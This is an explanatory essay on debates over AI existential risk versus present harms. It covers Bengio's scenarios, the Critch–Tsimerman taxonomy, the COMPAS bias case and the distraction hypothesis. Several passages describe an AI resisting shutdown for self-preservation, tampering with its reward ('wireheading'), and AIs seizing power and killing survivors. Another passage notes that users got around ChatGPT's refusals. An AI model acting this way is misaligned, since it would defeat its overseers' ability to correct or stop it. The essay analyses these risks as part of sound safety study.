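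Deliberate misuse is the simplest way for this to happen. Once a method for building a rogue AI is public, one genocidal person with the skills and equipment could build one and instruct it to destroy humanity. Bengio thinks such people are fairly rare and that humanity has been safe from them mainly because they lacked the means. Building a nuclear bomb takes huge amounts of money and expertise, and the bomb destroys one city or region, whereas anyone can copy software and anyone who can write a sentence can instruct a chatbot. OpenAI had tried to make ChatGPT refuse to produce racist or violent text, but people found ways around the restrictions within months.

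A rogue AI could also arise by accident. An army preparing for cyberwar, or a company fighting for market share, may find that its AI works better with more autonomy. The AI then chooses its own intermediate steps towards the goal. It might decide, for instance, that it needs more computing power and turn most of the planet into computers, which would kill everyone even though nobody had asked it to cause harm.

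### How an AI might come to protect itself

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to earn as much money as possible over ten years. The agent would earn less if somebody switched it off in the second year, so it rates plans higher when they make a shutdown less likely. Self-preservation has become an instrumental goal, as it did for the paperclip machine.

For this to happen, the agent has to plan ahead, understand that people can switch it off, and have some way to stop them. It also has to prioritize the money over obeying a shutdown order. Developers could try to train it to put obedience first, but Bengio wrote in his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably.

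Bengio's May essay describes another possible origin, called wireheading. Developers train many AI systems by giving them a numerical reward for good work. A clever enough system might discover that it can tamper with the reward, and its main goal could then become to keep the reward coming and stop anyone from interfering. The name comes from experiments in which an animal could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of its own brain, and kept pressing until it died of hunger or thirst. The experiments show how a creature can abandon the purpose its rewards originally served, but they don't support the idea that it would also protect itself. An AI would have to look much further ahead than the animal did to see that it must survive to keep collecting its reward.

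Competition could produce a similar result without any single system changing its goals. Developers copy the AI systems that perform best, and more autonomous ones may perform better, so each round of copying would favour autonomy. Somebody might also program an AI to survive, perhaps because they wanted it to be more like a person.

### Why a safe recipe is not enough

Bengio was "quite confident" that people could build a superhuman AI that was both useful and safe, as long as it only answered questions and had no goals. But somebody else could write a small program that prompts this AI for the next step and then carries out the answer, so the design protects people only if everybody follows it. A program called Auto-GPT had already used ChatGPT this way, which was harmless because ChatGPT was not capable enough to be dangerous.

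The FAQ also includes a poll that makes the argument easier to examine. It asks experts for four probabilities:

- $P_A$: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- $P_B$: if so, somebody will deliberately give it a catastrophic aim.
- $P_C$: if so, somebody will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- $P_D$: if either of these happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

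The risk is then roughly

$$P_A \times \bigl(1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\bigr) \times (1-P_D).$$

The middle part is the chance that misuse or misalignment happens at least once, assuming that neither makes the other more likely. With invented values of 50% for $P_A$ and $P_C$, 90% for $P_B$ and 80% for $P_D$, the risk is 9.5%. If alignment research reduced $P_C$ to zero, the risk would still be 9%, because somebody would probably misuse the AI anyway. Better defences would help much more, since raising $P_D$ to 98% would reduce the risk to just under 1%. These results depend on the numbers chosen. The formula does not give the probability of extinction, because Bengio also counts severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophic.

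He adds that giving only a thousandth as many people access to such an AI would reduce the risk by almost as large a factor. That is true if misuse was unlikely to begin with, but the reduction is smaller if it was likely. If a million people have access and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a catastrophic order, somebody almost certainly will give one. With a thousand people the chance is about 1%, roughly a hundredfold reduction. That is still a large improvement, though restricting access would help less if the danger came from a flaw in the model itself, which every copy would share.

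### Would the defenders have powerful AI too?

Bengio said little about $P_D$ in his May essay. A reader addressed this gap in a comment on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8*, which had summarised the essay. The reader argued that a rogue AI would have to defeat people who had superhuman or near-superhuman AIs of their own, rather than the humanity of 2023. Since few people want to commit genocide, the reader reasoned, most of the powerful AIs should be on the defenders' side.

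Another reader replied that AI might improve itself so quickly that a rogue system would appear before the defences. The defenders' AI would also have to be safe and aligned, which could make it slower to develop and more limited than an AI whose makers did not care about safety.

Bengio responded to the objection in June and accepted much of it. He agreed that a large and diverse set of safe AIs would help against a rogue one of similar intelligence, and he wanted far more research on defensive AI. He worried most that somebody would find an improvement that made one system much more intelligent than all the others. Its handlers would have "something like dynamite in their hands". He wanted international organisations to develop the most powerful systems, with committees making the important decisions.

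The possibility of such a jump is the best reply, because it explains why having more AIs might not save the defenders. The argument therefore depends on how evenly AI progresses. If many developers improve their systems in small steps, the defenders have a good chance of keeping up, although an attacker still needs only one gap in their defenses.

Using AI to defend against the genocidal humans Bengio describes may bring society closer to Cotra's obsolescence regime. A country that needs AI to protect it from other people's AI can't switch its own off, and has to trust it with some of the most important decisions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a more general version of this trap, in which the only feasible answer to problems caused by AI may be to rely on it even more.

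### Whose intent?

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort scenarios by who, if anyone, intends to kill. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans. They tell a story for each category and place any scenario that fits more than one category in the first one it fits.

| Who intends to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's story | Nearest position |
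|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farms, and people starve | Cotra's obsolescence regime at its worst |
| A state | Drones retaliate under preset rules until border conflicts become a world war | Bengio on military competition |
| An institution | A robotics company fighting governments releases a pathogen | Bengio on misuse |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse with AI in simulated worlds, then attack | Bengio's genocidal humans |
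| An AI | AIs seize power, build an economy that runs without people, then kill the survivors | Yudkowsky's conflict, or Cotra's schemers |

The taxonomy separates Cotra's scenario from Bengio's quite well, but it divides Bengio's accidental route between two rows. An AI that released a virus to stop climate change would intend to kill, but one that covered the planet with computers might not, and would then belong in the first row with Tegmark's extinction as a side effect. The row for states is also odd, because no leader in that scenario wants to kill almost everyone. Critch and Tsimerman borrow a rule from criminal law under which an intent to kill some people is enough, even if the other deaths are collateral damage. For anyone trying to prevent the war, the automated escalation would matter more than the original intent.

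The taxonomy also leaves out futures in which people survive but hold no power. Such a future could be an existential catastrophe under the definition used here, and it may be a more likely outcome of Cotra's scenario than mass starvation.

In four of the five stories, machines take over much of the economy or the armed forces before most people die. Even the AIs that set out to kill people wait until they can run an economy without human workers. The exception is the plot by individuals, which could succeed in a society that had never become dependent on AI.

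## Present harms, the charge of distraction, and the feature's reception

In all five of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, almost everybody dies. Smith's published work is instead about people who lose a mortgage or a job partly because of a computer program. The best sources for her position are a letter she co-signed in 2021 and a talk she gave in 2022, both as policy director of Data & Society.

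### Harm that has already happened

Smith and three people from the AI Now Institute, then part of New York University, sent the letter to a task force planning a shared computing service for American AI researchers. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) opposed the plan, mainly because the government would have to rent the computers from the same few companies that already dominated AI. They also objected that the mistakes and excesses of powerful algorithms were already harming many people, particularly in marginalised communities. Their examples included discrimination in housing, financial services and hiring, and language models that picked up prejudices from the internet. They wrote that promoting economic growth while this continued raised the question of "whether certain communities are considered expendable".

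This is as close as the letter comes to calling present harms a catastrophe, and it doesn't compare them with extinction. The letter is about the power that AI's owners already have, whereas Tegmark and Yudkowsky worry about the power an AI might gain. Smith and her co-signatories put "advances" in scare quotes and attribute the progress of the 2010s to computing power and data instead of research breakthroughs. That claim has held up poorly, given the mathematics AI has since done, but their case about harm doesn't depend on it, because a very capable system can still discriminate.

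In April 2022 Smith told a panel for British parliamentarians why it was so hard to say how widespread the damage was. Her remarks are in the Institute for the Future of Work's *International learnings on algorithmic impact assessments*. Anyone redesigning a highway has to study how it will affect the people living nearby, she said, but nobody had to report anything about the algorithms that help decide who gets a loan. The harms fall unevenly, appear only once a system is in use, and are often visible only in the aggregate, since a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection.

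Smith wanted companies to assess these effects before and after they automated an important decision. She described the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, an American bill that would have required companies to report to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission would have published information on how to contest decisions. She was not optimistic about the bill's chances, and it never passed. She expected that without such a law, companies would choose their own criteria for evaluating their products. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Governance and the State of Impact Assessment* (2021) lists her among the speakers at an event that asked whether impact assessments promise too much.

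### A worked example: the COMPAS score

The 2021 letter cites, among other evidence, a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. American courts have used such scores in decisions about bail and sentencing. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years.

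COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. It had made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, giving a lower-risk rating to 47.7% of those who did reoffend, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides could be right. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 50 future reoffenders in the first and 30 in the second. A program flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, 20 of them wrongly, and 30 in the second, 12 of them wrongly. That means it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend,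 or 40%, compared with 12 of 70 in the second, or about 17%.

Researchers soon proved that this is a general problem. If two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can make a flag equally predictive of reoffending in both groups and also give them the same rates of false positives and false negatives. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and defendants in Broward County had no say in that decision.

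ProPublica's figures illustrate Smith's point about aggregates well, because no defendant could have found this pattern in their own case. ProPublica found it only because it could get the scores through a public records request, an option a bank's loan applicants usually don't have. The figures don't show how many people spent longer in jail because of a wrong score, since judges could disregard the scores.

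The harms in this example are not existential risks under the definition used here. Calling such harms a catastrophe is a claim about how much they matter, and a reasonable one if the same faulty program judges millions of people. But it doesn't follow that larger dangers are unreal or that people should stop discussing them, and neither claim appears in the letter or Smith's talk.

### "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday"

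In late June 2023, shortly before the feature appeared, *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* for concentrating on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) summarise the criticism as two claims, that talk of speculative future systems diverts attention from demonstrated harms and that this suits technology companies. They call the first claim the distraction hypothesis.

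The philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to Nature in *Big bang, low bar*. Price had co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was not neutral. He argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it, which doesn't require anyone to believe that extinction is likely. Emergency rooms send many healthy people for heart tests because missing a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Dismissing a risk to eight billion people therefore requires much better evidence than investigating it does.

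Price uses commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, to set what he calls a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. The limit is crude because a flight lasts a few hours and the development of AI has no comparable unit. Still, the 10% chance of extinction in Tegmark's asteroid comparison is a million times higher, which is too large a gap for any plausible adjustment to close.

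An obvious objection is that anyone could then block anything by inventing a terrible enough outcome. Price answers that it matters who is giving the warning. Those warning about AI included some of the field's leading scientists, and the probabilities they gave were far from tiny. He thought Nature could not have had the expertise to dismiss them, and called the dismissal "little short of reckless".

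I find no good reply to this in the editorial's own terms, as Price quotes them, but it answers only part of the complaint.

Price shows that people shouldn't ignore the risk, but not how much time or money it deserves. Nature also said that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price treats this claim as an attack on the scientists' motives, but it could be true even if all of them were sincere. The part about regulation doesn't fit the spring of 2023 well, though, because the pause letter had asked governments to impose a moratorium.

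Price recommended working on both kinds of risk. He saw no reason for a community with limited resources to split in two, particularly when decisions made now may restrict later choices.

### Can smaller harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) offers a different way to connect the two sides. A decisive existential risk comes from a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through many less severe disruptions. Each one weakens society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where no single emission has much effect.

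Her example is set in 2035. Convincing fakes have made it nearly impossible to tell what is real, and governments use AI to watch their citizens, who start to censor themselves and stop trusting institutions. Trading algorithms make markets less stable. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack communications and power networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, causing blackouts in a world already weakened by these problems.

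None of this requires superintelligence, whereas Cotra's obsolescence regime and Yudkowsky's scenario do. The last step is the difficult one, because showing that damage would mount doesn't show that it would be permanent. Societies have recovered from wars, plagues and financial crashes, sometimes several at once. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical threshold lies and how anyone would recognise it.

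Her account also changes which present harms look most urgent. Insecure power networks matter a great deal in the 2035 story, while a biased loan decision matters mainly through its effect on trust and inequality. Somebody with Smith's concerns might object to that ranking, because a person wrongly refused a loan has a complaint even if civilisation is never in danger.

### Testing the distraction hypothesis

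Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

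The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. But participants still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and rated the two about equally serious.

The second study is less reassuring than the paper's title. Participants who had read headlines about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The headlines also seemed to make participants think immediate harms were more likely, by 0.36 points, but after adjustment that difference could easily be due to chance.

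The larger third study did not reproduce the drop. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely in that sample. The designs differed slightly. Participants in the second study rated one statement about each kind of outcome, while those in the third rated all of them. "No consistent evidence of distraction" is a fair summary, but the title's "do not distract" is a bit too strong.

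The experiments also miss much of what worried the critics. Reading five headlines is very different from following months of coverage, and the questionnaire reminded everyone of immediate harms by asking about them directly. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions, which provides little evidence about how governments or funders divide their time and money. A minister who spends an afternoon on extinction and never reaches the agenda item on biased hiring has been distracted, even if the minister's opinions haven't changed.

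There is a little evidence on whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that attention needn't be a fixed quantity. If worry about extinction makes people take the social effects of AI more seriously, some of the extra attention may go to discrimination or privacy. He cites a study by Grunewald, who looked at several measures of attention and resources for work on present harms after the spring of 2023 and found a substantial increase rather than the decline critics feared. The warnings may not have caused the increase, since many other things happened in those months, including the spread of ChatGPT.

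Häggström, who says he mostly sympathizes with the AI safety side, also found that demands for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from people working on present harms. He thinks the argument depends on whether existential risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, who co-signed the 2021 letter with Smith, has called that risk a "ghost story". Even a small diversion of effort is a waste if she is right, but some diversion may be justified if she is wrong. In that case, the distraction hypothesis could be true without being much of an objection.

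### The coverage in 2023 and the road to Bletchley Park

The Guardian published its feature when alarming coverage of AI was already common. Roe and Perkins examined 671 British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023 and classed 37% as being about impending danger. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, looked at whole articles published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release by 18 popular English-language news sites, including the Guardian. They collected an average of 132 articles a month from before the release and 842 a month from after it. Google's search results may favour recent articles, which would exaggerate the increase, but probably not by enough to explain it.

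The share of articles that used the language of danger in sentences about AI rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Because there were many more articles overall, the number using such language rose from about 50 a month to about 380. Two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences and counted separately. The share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% by one count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other.

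Extinction accounted for only part of this shift. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of it to particular uses of AI, such as fraud and abuse, while broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled their share. Coverage of some present harms therefore grew alongside coverage of vaguer fears, which fits poorly with a simple version of the distraction hypothesis. The finding doesn't show that discrimination got more attention. The data also end on 31 May, one day after the Statement on AI Risk and more than a month before the feature.

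Politicians had also taken up the subject by then. The British government announced on 7 June that it would host an international summit on AI safety, and held it at Bletchley Park in November. The feature came a month after the announcement, so it can't have prompted the summit, and there is no evidence that it influenced the agenda. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union issued a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm but also mentioned bias and privacy. Governments can easily mention a concern in a declaration without acting on it, so this is only weak evidence that they were still paying attention to present harms.

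### What became of the feature

Little response to the feature can still be traced. AI Authority summarised it in its newsletter, a podcast read it aloud, and people commented on it in online forums. Published critiques and scholarly citations, if any exist, are hard to find. Hoes and Gilardi cite Nature's editorial and Hanna and Bender's article, but not the Guardian's five scenarios. Price chose the Nature editorial as his main target and also criticised a Washington Post article from 5 July, within days of the feature. Both pieces dismissed existential risk, which gave him a position to argue against. The Guardian feature collected five short answers with no common thesis, which made it harder to rebut and perhaps easier to forget.

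The form itself has survived. Axios used a similar one in September 2026.
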